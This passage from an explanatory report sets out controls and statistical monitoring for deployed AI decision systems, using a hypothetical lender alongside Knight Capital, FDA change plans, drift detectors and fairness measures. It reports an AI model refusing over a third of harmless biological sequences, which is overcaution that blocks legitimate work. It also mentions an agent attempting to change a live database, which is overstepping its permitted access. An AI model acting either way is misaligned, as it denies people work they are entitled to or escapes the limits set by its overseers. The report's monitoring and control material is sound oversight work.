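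The cap does much less against a smaller fault. An update that doubled the number of holds would produce about 166 an hour, stay under the cap and add 2,000 holds a day. A tighter cap would catch this but might also interfere during a real wave of fraud. The lender has to decide in advance what happens when the cap is reached, because letting all further payments through would help fraudsters and holding them all would defeat the purpose of the cap. Sending them to staff is a compromise that works only while staff can keep up.

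Stanford Law School lists a "rate and scope limiter" alongside kill switches as a tool for responding to incidents. A limiter that runs all the time doesn't depend on someone noticing the incident first.

### Limits that depend on the model's judgement

Software outside the model can enforce limits on amounts, actions, tools and rates, because it only has to compare a number with a limit or a name with a list. If the lender's payment system rejects every hold above $5,000, the model cannot place a larger one even if it misunderstands its instructions. If the agent that tried to change a live database had lacked permission to write to it, the attempt would have failed.

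The rule "Do not refuse anyone because of false information" cannot work this way, because someone or something has to judge whether the information is false and whether it affected the decision. The lender could turn part of the rule into an external check, for example by blocking any refusal that cites an item missing from the customer's file. That check would still miss refusals based on errors in the file.

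In practice, many rules depend on the model's judgement. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that people write for Claude Code in instruction files. Under a strict standard, only 4.4% of the rules had a matching control built into the product. An automated classifier had put the figure at 16.6%, but human annotators rejected about two-thirds of its matches. The other rules may still influence the agent, but no built-in control stops it from breaking them.

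Organisations can add their own external controls. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how Gusto, a payroll company, sends its agents' tool requests through a separate system that restricts their permissions before auto mode's classifier evaluates an action. One user at Gusto also switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks every tool call by hand.

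Limits that depend on a model's judgement can also change when the model is replaced. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen biological sequences for hazards and recorded how often they refused. Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused. Claude Sonnet 5 refused for 82.8% of toxin sequences and 37.6% of harmless ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused for 76.4% and 6.6%. If an organisation relies on refusals as its safeguard, switching models could remove that safeguard or block a third of legitimate work.

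A separate classifier falls between these kinds of limit. It runs outside the model that makes the decision, so that model cannot simply bypass it, but its output is still a judgement that can be wrong. The lender would do well to use fixed external limits to prevent the worst outcomes, and classifiers for the cases that such limits cannot describe.

### Knight Capital and pre-trade limits

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, traded out of control for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

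Knight's system for sending orders to exchanges, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones. It included a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, reusing a flag that had formerly switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed the mistake.

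At about 8:01 on the morning of the launch, an internal system began sending emails that referred to SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders for trades it had already completed. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, almost 1,500 a second. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring tool sent no alerts, did not show the account's limit and could not stop orders. Knight tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, but this activated Power Peg on them too.

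Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold. The account holding them had a $2 million limit. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed the limit within the first second, too fast for a person to react but not for an automatic block tied to the limit. The SEC also noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a control could have exposed the mismatch between the 212 orders that entered and the millions that left.

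US law already required such limits. The market access rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject orders before they reach the market if they would breach pre-set credit or capital thresholds. The controls must also reject orders that look like duplicates, or whose price or size is outside appropriate limits, assessed individually or over a short period. The broker must keep its financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control", and its chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

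Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect. Staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but neglected their design and did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Ten months before the disaster, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed that system without broadly considering whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

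Brokers still make some of these mistakes. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, reports that firms have set limits at unreasonable levels, left some types of order out of their checks, and failed to restore limits after temporary increases. Some have relied on separate controls without considering total activity across them. FINRA recommends that firms stop some orders with "hard" blocks, which nobody can release, and others with "soft" blocks, which trained staff can release if they record their reasons and a supervisor reviews them. The lender could use a hard block for its hourly cap on holds and a soft block for unusually large credit increases.

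### Separation of duties and approval of changes

A technical limit offers little protection if one person can quietly remove it. Under separation of duties, the person who requests or makes a change cannot also approve it. The control identifies who made the request, checks that a different authorised person has approved it, and releases or rejects the change. Emett and colleagues propose separating the power to configure an AI system from the power to approve or review its outputs. At the lender, an engineer who wanted to lower the confidence threshold could not approve the change or review the decisions that followed.

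In accounting, this arrangement makes fraud harder because two people have to collude. But if one AI agent proposes a credit increase and another copy of the same model approves it, both may miss the same problems, as two filters can. An AI system that assigns work can also undermine a formal separation of duties. Emett and colleagues describe one that sent an internal audit project to a junior employee whose expertise had been tagged incorrectly. The company added a second check before high-risk work could be routed. Several agents may also hold individually harmless permissions that are dangerous in combination.

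Approval of changes should cover more than the model. Emett and colleagues include prompts, thresholds and the sources from which a system retrieves information, each with a version history and a plan for reversing changes. A one-word edit to the lender's prompt could affect more decisions than a month of ordinary software updates. But if managers must approve dozens of changes a week, they may start approving them without checking them.

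### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a manufacturer describe future changes to an AI device in a predetermined change control plan when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without another application. The FDA set out its recommendations for these plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current version in August 2025.

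A plan has three parts:

- A description of each specific change, including whether the software will make it automatically and how often.
- A protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes, with acceptance criteria that the manufacturer fixes beforehand.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the protocol deals with the risks.

One of the FDA's invented examples is software that warns intensive care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its ability to detect instability stays within a stated margin of the original device's. A new version that meets these criteria needs no new application. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts, the manufacturer must apply again before advertising this, because the plan did not cover that use. In another example, the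 manufacturer makes a change that its plan allows but cannot test it by the agreed method, so it must also submit a new application.

Only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. One company has published the results of an update to Fibresolve, software that analyses chest scans to help diagnose a form of lung scarring. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions on the same 300 patients. The plan required evidence that the new version was not worse by 10 percentage points or more at either detecting the disease or recognising its absence.

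The new version detected the disease in 44.6% of patients who had it, compared with 41.0% for the old one. That is three more patients out of 83, and the true change could plausibly be anything from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 9.1. The update therefore passed easily, although the data do not show that it is better. The company kept the old version for patients who lacked the extra measurements the new one needs.

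The choice of margin matters because a drop of 10 points from 41.0% would mean missing about a quarter of the patients whom the old version detects. The reference point also matters, because if each update could be slightly worse than the previous one, a series of approved updates could add up to a large decline. The FDA's intensive care example avoids this by always comparing the new version with the original device.

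The lender could adapt the method by approving monthly retraining in advance, provided that the new model makes no more errors than the original on a fixed set of cases and that approval rates for each group stay within a stated range. A new source of data or a new type of decision would still need separate approval.

### Staged release

Even an approved change may behave differently with real customers, so the lender can first run the new version alongside the old one without letting it affect anyone. Emett and colleagues recommend such tests before a retrained model returns to use. If the two versions disagree on 0.2% of a million daily decisions, reviewers have 2,000 cases a day to examine, although these cases won't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

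The lender can then give the new version a small share of live decisions. If the update makes 1 decision in 1,000 seriously wrong, using it for 1% of decisions produces 10 serious errors a day instead of 1,000. By the rule of three, the lender needs 3,000 reviewed decisions with no serious errors to rule out a rate that high, which the new version would make in about seven hours. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 decisions, or 30 days at the same share. Staged release is therefore much better at catching frequent errors than rare ones.

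It also depends on which decisions the early stages include. If the lender starts with its own employees' accounts, it may see no self-employed customers. Knight also installed its new code in stages, beginning on 27 July, but the stock exchange programme that would use the code did not start until 1 August, so until then the servers with the new code had no orders from that programme to process.

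## Detecting change from the stream of decisions

A new version can pass every stage of its release and get worse later. The lender's preventive controls will stop some of the extra errors, but the lender needs detective controls to notice when the rest become more common. How soon it notices depends mainly on how many errors its staff find each day and how many false alarms they are willing to investigate.

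### Three kinds of drift

Each of the three kinds of drift shows up in a different part of the lender's data:

| What changes | Example at the lender | Where it shows | What still looks normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | An advertising campaign raises the self-employed share of applicants from 10% to 15% | The mix of applications | The system's answer to any given application |
| Behaviour | A supplier's update makes the system stricter about irregular income | Its answers on a fixed set of old cases | The mix of applications |
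| Link to outcomes | In a recession, borrowers whom the model rates at a 3% risk of default start defaulting at 5% | Defaults, months later | The applications and the answers |

Hospitals have the same problem. New instruments can shift laboratory values, which *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* calls dataset drift. New treatment guidelines can change how patients' data relate to their outcomes, which is concept drift.

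The lender can often tell a change in inputs from a change in the system's behaviour by rerunning its baseline set of old cases. If refusals have risen but the system still gives the same answers to those cases, the applicants have probably changed. Rerunning old cases won't reveal a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, because the system can keep giving similar applicants the same answers after those answers have stopped being right.

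Drift does not always cause harm. The system may handle the extra self-employed applicants well. Where the lender can count serious errors directly, that count is better to monitor than the mix of applications.

### A fixed limit on a daily count

The simplest detector, called a c-chart, compares each day's count with a fixed number. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) describes it as "memory-less" because it ignores earlier days.

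Suppose for now that the lender finds every serious error on the day it happens. An alarm goes off when the day's count exceeds the ceiling of 20, which happens by chance about once in 600 days at the normal rate of 10 errors a day. If an update doubles that rate to 20, each day has a 44% chance of exceeding the ceiling, so the alarm comes after about 2.3 days on average (1 ÷ 0.44). Multiplying this delay by the 10 extra errors a day gives about 23 extra serious errors by the time the alarm goes off.

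Moving the limit trades false alarms against delay:

| Alarm at | False alarms | Average delay if errors rise to 20 a day | Average delay if errors rise to 15 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 or more | Once in 70 days | 1.4 days | 4 days |
| 21 or more | Once in 600 days | 2.3 days | 12 days |
| 25 or more | Once in 58 years | 6.4 days | 90 days |

With a limit of 25, staff would hardly ever chase a false alarm. But a rise to 15 errors a day would typically go unnoticed for three months, adding about 450 errors.

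These figures assume that errors occur independently, but one faulty data feed might cause several in an afternoon. If clustering doubled the variance of the daily count and left the average at 10, the count would reach 21 or more about once in 47 days under the usual statistical model for clustered counts. Counts on neighbouring days can also be correlated. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, report strong day-to-day correlation in the measurements online platforms use in experiments. The lender should therefore check its limit against its own past counts before trusting the 600-day figure.

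### The cumulative sum chart

Counts of 16, 14, 17, 13 and 18 on successive days would not trigger an alarm set at 21, even though such a run would be very unlikely if the average were still 10. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, detects such runs by adding each day's excess to a running total.

The lender first chooses a rise that it wants to catch quickly, for example from 10 errors a day (λ₀) to 15 (λ₁). It then needs a reference value *k* between the two. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the standard choice:

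*k* = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀) = 5 / ln 1.5 ≈ 12.3

Each day the lender adds the new count *Y* to the running total *C* and subtracts *k*. If the result is negative, it resets the total to zero:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *Y*ₜ − *k*)

While errors average 10 a day, the subtraction outweighs the count on most days and the total stays near zero. Once they average 15, it climbs by about 2.7 a day. The lender raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A threshold of 15.8 keeps false alarms at least 600 days apart on average, and the five counts above would pass it on the last day:

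| Day | Serious errors | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 17 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 13 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 18 | 16.5 |

This chart takes about six days on average to detect a rise to 15 errors a day, half as long as the fixed limit of 21 takes. It is slightly slower than the fixed limit to detect a doubling to 20, because a single day's count is rarely enough to push the total past the threshold.

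*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the mathematics, explains that for a given false alarm rate, the fixed limit has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs. It takes longer on average than a CUSUM to catch a small change, because it ignores past data. In the survey's demonstration, the average of a noisy signal rises at observation 500 by a tenth of its standard deviation, too little to see on a graph. A CUSUM catches the change 60 observations later. Halving its threshold would have caught the change much sooner, but would also have set off a false alarm at observation 112.

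### What fewer checks cost

Nobody at the lender can examine a million decisions a day, so staff might check a random 1% of them. They would then find 0.1 serious errors a day when the system is at its limit and 0.2 a day after a doubling. To see what this does to the delay, the lender can use the standard approximation for the best possible detector, which Xie and colleagues also give:

delay ≈ ln(time between false alarms) / information gained per day

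The information is the average strength of the evidence that one day's count provides for the new rate over the old one, measured on a logarithmic scale. Its technical name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For counts of independent errors it equals λ₁ ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀). With false alarms once in 600 days, the calculation for a doubling is:

- All decisions checked: information = 20 ln 2 − 10 ≈ 3.86 a day, so delay ≈ 6.4 / 3.86 ≈ 1.7 days.
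- 1% of decisions checked: information = 0.2 ln 2 − 0.1 ≈ 0.0386 a day, so delay ≈ 6.4 / 0.0386 ≈ 166 days, or over five months.

With a 1% sample, the information falls a hundredfold and the approximate delay rises a hundredfold. This overstates the delay, because the approximation is accurate only when plenty of information arrives between false alarms, and the sample yields only about 60 serious errors in 600 days. An exact calculation for a CUSUM with false alarms once in 600 days gives a delay of about eight weeks. Even a very simple rule has a shorter delay than the approximation gives. If the lender counted the errors in its sample every 30 days and investigated when there were seven or more, it would have a false alarm about once in 900 days and would catch the doubling after about 76 days.

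So checking 1% of decisions makes the delay roughly thirty times longer at this false alarm rate, and the gap widens if the lender wants fewer false alarms. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 0.6 days to the delay if staff check every decision and about 60 days if they check 1%. Even without that change, the eight-week delay from checking 1% allows about 560 extra serious errors, compared with 17 under full checking.

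Small counts also make the baseline uncertain. Heidema and colleagues simulated CUSUM charts for counts that average 0.1 per observation, as in the lender's sample. They estimated the normal rate from 1,000 earlier observations, which would be almost three years of daily counts. The average time between false alarms still varied from chart to chart, with a standard deviation equal to 44% of its mean, because some baseline periods happened to contain more events than others. They propose a method for choosing thresholds that allows for this uncertainty. It detected nine major outbreaks, with one false alarm, in records from 2017 to 2023 of travellers who returned home with chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus.

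The lender could also target its checks. Suppose that half of its serious errors are baseless payment holds, and that the same fault doubles them from 5 to 10 a day. At five minutes each, staff could review all of the roughly 2,000 daily holds in about 170 hours of work a day. By the approximation, they would notice the doubling in a little over three days. The 1% random sample takes about 830 hours of work a day and would detect the change far more slowly. But reviewing only holds would miss a rise in wrongful refusals, so the lender still needs some random checks of other decisions.

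### Distance between distributions

Applications, confidence scores and approvals are far more plentiful than serious errors, and the lender records them anyway. Many monitoring tools therefore compare the current distribution of such data with a baseline. A common measure in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). The lender divides the data into bins, calculates the following quantity for each bin, and adds up the results:

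(observed share − expected share) × ln(observed share / expected share)

If the self-employed share of applicants rises from 10% to 15%, the population stability index (PSI), calculated with two bins (self-employed and everyone else), is about 0.023. The PSI would reach the standard industry threshold of 0.2 only if the share rose to about 27%. Yet under its evidence register, the lender must act once the share exceeds 15%. A general-purpose threshold can therefore be far too loose to catch a change that matters to a particular system.

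With small samples, the PSI has the opposite fault and raises false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data in which nothing had changed. With 50 records a day, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records a day, it raised one on about 12 days, and with 300 or more it raised none.

Another common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and calculates how likely chance is to produce a gap that big. In Singh's simulations it raised few false alarms and, at its best, raised an alarm on 90% of days after a shift in people's ages. The simulated samples had at most 500 records, but if the lender compared a million decisions with a baseline of a million, a gap of only 0.2 percentage points would be statistically significant. Almost any ordinary day's decisions would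 differ from the baseline by that much, so the lender should set its alarm by the size of the gap rather than its statistical significance.

A CUSUM can also take a distance as its input. *A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection* describes a model that screens recordings of coughs. The researchers measured the distance between newer recordings and those used in development, then applied a CUSUM to find where that distance began to grow.

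Monitoring inputs does not help if performance falls while the inputs barely change. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but none of the input monitors gave a reliable signal. They compared 22 input features at every step, so scattered alerts occurred by chance even before the drift began, and the alerts did not track the size of the drift.

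### Why daily significance tests raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when used once. If the lender runs a fresh test every day on a system that never changes, it has a better than even chance of a false alarm within 14 days. Over a year it should expect about 18 false alarms, and the chance of having none is below 1 in 100 million.

Retesting all the data collected so far each day doesn't solve this. The tests overlap, so the risk of a false alarm grows more slowly, but it still grows with every test. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), written for companies that compare versions of their websites, warns that stopping at the first significant result can push this risk well above the stated 5%.

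The lender could require stronger evidence from each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the total risk at or below 5% but makes each test slower to catch a real change. Singh reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, although the detailed results list identical counts with and without it. Perini and colleagues favour group sequential designs, in which the analyst plans a limited number of checks in advance and sets the evidence required at each. These designs suit an experiment that will end, but a lender has to keep monitoring indefinitely.

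Other sequential tests remain valid however often and however long someone checks them. One such test can be built as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The lender starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and each day multiplies it by how many times likelier that day's count *x* would be at 20 errors a day than at 10. This factor is 2^*x* × e^(−10). A count of 10 multiplies the stake by about 0.05, a count of 15 by 1.5, and a count of 20 by 48.

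While the true rate is 10 or lower, the stake cannot grow on average. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. So the lender can check the stake every day, or every minute, and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of ever raising a false alarm.

But a long quiet period ruins the bettor. Ten days with counts of 10 would shrink the stake to less than a trillionth of its original size, and the bettor would then need days of a real rise to win it back. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, avoids this by splitting the stake among bets, one starting on each possible day. The bet that starts on day *t* gets a share of 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)), and the shares add up to 1.

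Later bets have smaller shares and need stronger evidence. If the lender used Farran's shares and tuned its bets to a doubling, the approximation suggests that it would take about three days to detect a doubling after 100 stable days, and more than four after 1,000. The best detector that allows a false alarm every 600 days takes 1.7 days. The extra delay is probably not worth it if an alarm takes up an analyst's morning, but it makes more sense if an alarm automatically shuts down the credit system.

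Farran built a detector on this principle to monitor a model's calibration, and compared it with seven standard ones on 10,000 synthetic data streams. Some of the results were:

| Detector | Streams with a false alarm | Delay after an abrupt change | Delay after a change that began in part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farran's detector | 3.8% | 77 observations | 1,919 observations |
| ADWIN, which compares older and newer data | 0.9% | 27 observations | 115 observations |
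| Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM | 99.6% | 1 observation | 70 observations |

ADWIN did best, although its false alarms are not guaranteed to stay this rare on longer streams. Page–Hinkley's speed means little, since it had usually raised an alarm before anything changed. Farran ran the standard detectors with their default settings, so Page–Hinkley's failure reflects a bad threshold more than a bad method. A team that uses a detector's default settings could get the same result.

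Farran's guarantee also assumes that observations are independent while the system is stable, which daily and weekly patterns would violate. The detector raises an alarm when calibration improves as well as when it worsens. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), which applies similar tests to surveys, warns that the analyst must choose the test's settings before looking at the data, or the guarantee fails.

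### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The example so far has assumed that the lender learns of each error on the day it happens. But a borrower may take six months to default, and a detector that compares predicted with actual defaults can't react to a change in this month's lending until then. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a detector that used correct labels raised alerts several steps late when the labels took a week to arrive. When they took a month, it raised none within the simulated period of about 33 days.

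If the lender refuses someone who would have repaid, no default or repayment will ever show that the refusal was wrong. A similar problem arises in medicine, where some AI systems can report on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals then lose their usual check, comparing readings for discrepancies. It suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. It says that reports of harm are unlikely to be enough, because people seldom report problems with medical devices.

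The lender can do something similar by having staff reassess a random sample of refusals. It could also approve a small random share of the applicants it would narrowly have refused, with a cap on losses, and see how many repay. Unlike reassessment, this produces real outcomes, but they still take months.

For faster warning, the lender needs proxies:

- **Complaints** come from people who noticed an error and bothered to report it. Suppose 30% of customers with a serious error complain, always two weeks later. A doubling of errors raises complaints from 3 to 6 a day, which a CUSUM would catch about five days after the complaints begin to rise. The total delay is about 19 days, and the harm about 190 extra errors. But complaints may also double because the lender has added a complaints button to its app.
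- **Missed first payments** appear months before defaults. They are useful only if the early trouble has the same causes as the later losses, which may not be true in a recession.
- **Reversals**, such as the share of payment holds that staff release, are quick to count. They depend on how carefully staff look, and busy staff may release fewer holds even as more of them are wrong.
- **Input and output distributions** are available at once and may have nothing to do with errors.

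A lender that relies on a proxy should keep checking it against true outcomes as they arrive. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on models allows for both kinds of evidence. It describes "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what happened, and "ongoing monitoring" of whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

Statisticians have tried to combine a few true labels with many estimated ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a model to estimate the missing labels, then uses the small set of true labels to correct those estimates. It reports faster and more accurate monitoring than methods that use only one kind of label. Methods that use no true labels can guarantee a false alarm rate only by assuming something about the model's calibration, which may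 itself have drifted. The lender could use 2,000 reviewed decisions a day to correct an AI judge's estimates for the other 998,000. But for errors as rare as 1 in 100,000, the reviewed decisions would still contain very few examples.

### Evidence from live systems

Most recent studies that measure detection delay use simulated or benchmark data, where the researcher knows when the change began. In live operation that moment is often unknown, so nobody can calculate the delay. The chikungunya records are real, but they track an illness and involve no AI system.

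*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* comes closer to the lender's situation. It used CUSUM charts, adjusted for patients' age and sex, to detect when AI products that read chest X-rays began to report a finding more or less often than expected. This feasibility study tracked the products' outputs as a proxy for their accuracy. The system kept raw monitoring data for 30 days. The researchers extracted the data from one of the two sites after that period, so they could report this part of the monitoring only for the other site. If the lender deletes its logs after a month, it will have the same trouble working out when a slow decline began.

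Faster detection is also useful only if someone can respond well. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) tested combinations of detectors and self-updating models on benchmark data. Earlier detection generally led to fewer errors, but one combination did better when detection came later. On one dataset, speed mattered only within the first 100 observations after the change. The detectors also differed greatly in how long they took, so the lender can infer little about one detector's delay from another's.

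### What NIST found

Rao and colleagues' report for NIST gives a wider view of current practice. In April and May 2025 the agency held three workshops, with 33, 26 and 157 participants. Participants included government staff, academics, and companies that build, host or use AI. The team also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted participants' statements by theme, and the team sorted extracts from the papers in the same way.

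Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, which at the lender might cover:

- **Functionality:** whether the system still makes accurate credit decisions.
- **Operations:** whether it stays available and responds in time.
- **Human factors:** whether customers and staff understand its outputs and use them sensibly.
- **Security:** whether fraudsters can manipulate it.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows lending law and the lender's own policies.
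- **Large-scale impacts:** whether it affects people's welfare beyond individual decisions, for example by shutting a whole town out of credit.

The detectors described above belong mostly to the first category, where participants seemed fairly clear about what to monitor but less sure how. For compliance it was the other way round. Human factors came up more often in the workshops than in the papers. Researchers may have neglected them, or the difference could reflect who attended the workshops.

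The most basic problem is a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. Participants wanted guidance on how to set a baseline, how large a deviation should trigger action, and what that action should be. Correct answers to compare outputs with are often late, expensive or unavailable. Logs may be scattered across several systems. Companies have little incentive to report incidents. Those using a supplier's model often can't see how it works or what has changed. Cost is another barrier, especially when people have to review the results.

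*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes that auditors treat the whole task as statistical and continuously estimate the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit. This approach fits the lender's claim about serious errors well. Applying it to fairness requires comparing groups, and some groups will supply far less information a day than the whole population. Someone must also have stated the limit in measurable terms, which the paper acknowledges is harder for safety than for fairness. The lender's own charts also would not show a problem that arises only when many firms' AI agents interact.

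Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how well any method works. They also leave open how often organisations should monitor, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" For failures it can count, the lender can decide by working out how many more would occur if it checked less often. If there are 10 extra serious errors a day, checking the same counts weekly instead of daily could delay detection by up to six days and allow up to 60 more errors. Checking every minute would gain the lender almost nothing for the defaults that will not appear for six months.

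## Keeping decisions fair across groups

A system can stay within the lender's limit of 10 serious errors a day while it refuses one group of customers more and more often. To notice this, the lender has to compare groups, and someone must first decide which figures should be equal across them.

### What should be equal

Suppose that 1,000 people in each of two groups apply for loans. In group A, 800 of them would repay, and in group B, 600 would. The lender's system decides as follows:

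| Applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 720 | 540 |
| Would repay, refused | 80 | 60 |
| Would default, approved | 40 | 80 |
| Would default, refused | 160 | 320 |

The main measures give different verdicts on these decisions:

- The ratio of approval rates is group B's rate divided by group A's. The system approves 62% of group B and 76% of group A, so the ratio is 0.62 / 0.76 ≈ 0.82. At a ratio of 1, the groups have what researchers call statistical parity.
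- Equal error rates mean that the system makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. The rate of wrongful refusals is the number of refused applicants who would repay, divided by all who would repay. It is 80/800 in group A and 60/600 in group B, or 10% in both. The rate of wrongful approvals is 40/200 and 80/400, or 20% in both.
- Calibration within groups means that a score has the same meaning in every group, so that P(repay | score = *s*, group = *g*) = *s* for each group *g*. If the lender treats "approved" as a score, 95% of group A's approved applicants repay (720/760) but only 87% of group B's (540/620).

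Both groups have grounds for complaint. Group B has a lower approval rate, but a third of group A's refused applicants would have repaid (80 of 240), compared with about a sixth of group B's (60 of 380), so group A seems to face a stricter standard.

A better model will not generally settle the argument. Among approved applicants, the odds of repayment are:

odds among approved = odds in the whole group × (share of repayers approved / share of defaulters approved)

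With equal error rates, the last factor is 90% / 20% = 4.5 in both groups. Multiplying it by the odds in the whole group, 4 to 1 for A and 1.5 to 1 for B, gives odds among approved applicants of 18 to 1 and 6.75 to 1, so approved applicants in group A are more likely to repay than those in group B. A model that made no mistakes would avoid this difference, but it would approve 80% of group A and 60% of group B, a ratio of 0.75. To equalise the approval rates, it would have to refuse people who would repay or approve people who would not.

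This conflict was central to a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high risk more often than white ones. COMPAS's defenders replied that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani and colleagues describe an auditing tool that confirmed both claims. The company behind COMPAS has not published its reasons for preferring some measures to others. The lender should name someone to choose between measures, and should record the reasons, because the choice determines whose complaint it will act on.

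Meeting one fairness measure can make another much worse. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, trained models to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. On one benchmark dataset, an ordinary model labelled men and women as high earners at rates 17 percentage points apart. A model trained to equalise those rates cut the gap to 0.4 points. But the gap between the shares of high-earning men and high-earning women correctly identified rose from 8 points to 32.

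A lender could also meet a target for approval rates without assessing applicants more carefully. Approving 140 of group B's refused applicants at random would equalise the rates in the table, but about 118 of them would default. Kaas and colleagues warn that statistical parity is especially easy to game this way.

### Large groups need a tolerance

As with drift, the lender makes so many decisions that a gap can be statistically significant but too small to matter. With 500,000 decisions per group, the difference between approval rates of 60% and 59.8% would be statistically significant.

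The useful question is whether the gap exceeds a tolerance *δ* that the lender has set beforehand. Pitsiorlas and colleagues write the two possibilities as:

|*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ| ≤ *δ*  or  |*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ| > *δ*

where *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ are the two approval rates. With a tolerance of 2 points, the gap of 0.2 is clearly acceptable, however significant it is.

There is no formula for setting the tolerance. US employment regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but they themselves call it "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). If the lender approved 60% of one group, the rule would allow it to approve as few as 48% of the other, which is 60,000 fewer approvals in 500,000 decisions. The lender would probably want a much tighter tolerance, particularly because several systems that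 are each within tolerance can together produce a large gap.

### Small groups and many comparisons

In small groups the lender has the opposite problem, because a gap that matters may not be significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs about this many cases in each group:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

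For a fall from 60% to 54%, *n* is about 1,065. If the lender compares a small group with a very large one, the small group needs only a little over 500.

Groups shrink quickly when characteristics are combined. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, five age bands and four regions make 200 subgroups, some of which may have only 20 applicants a day. A daily test comparing 20 applicants with 20 others would detect a fall from 60% to 54% about 7% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. Testing all 200 subgroups every day would also produce about 10 false alarms a day. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms, which on most days would not include the group with the real problem.

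The four-fifths rule is also unreliable in small samples. If two groups of 50 have the same true approval rate of 60%, the ratio of their observed rates will fall below 0.8 about one time in six.

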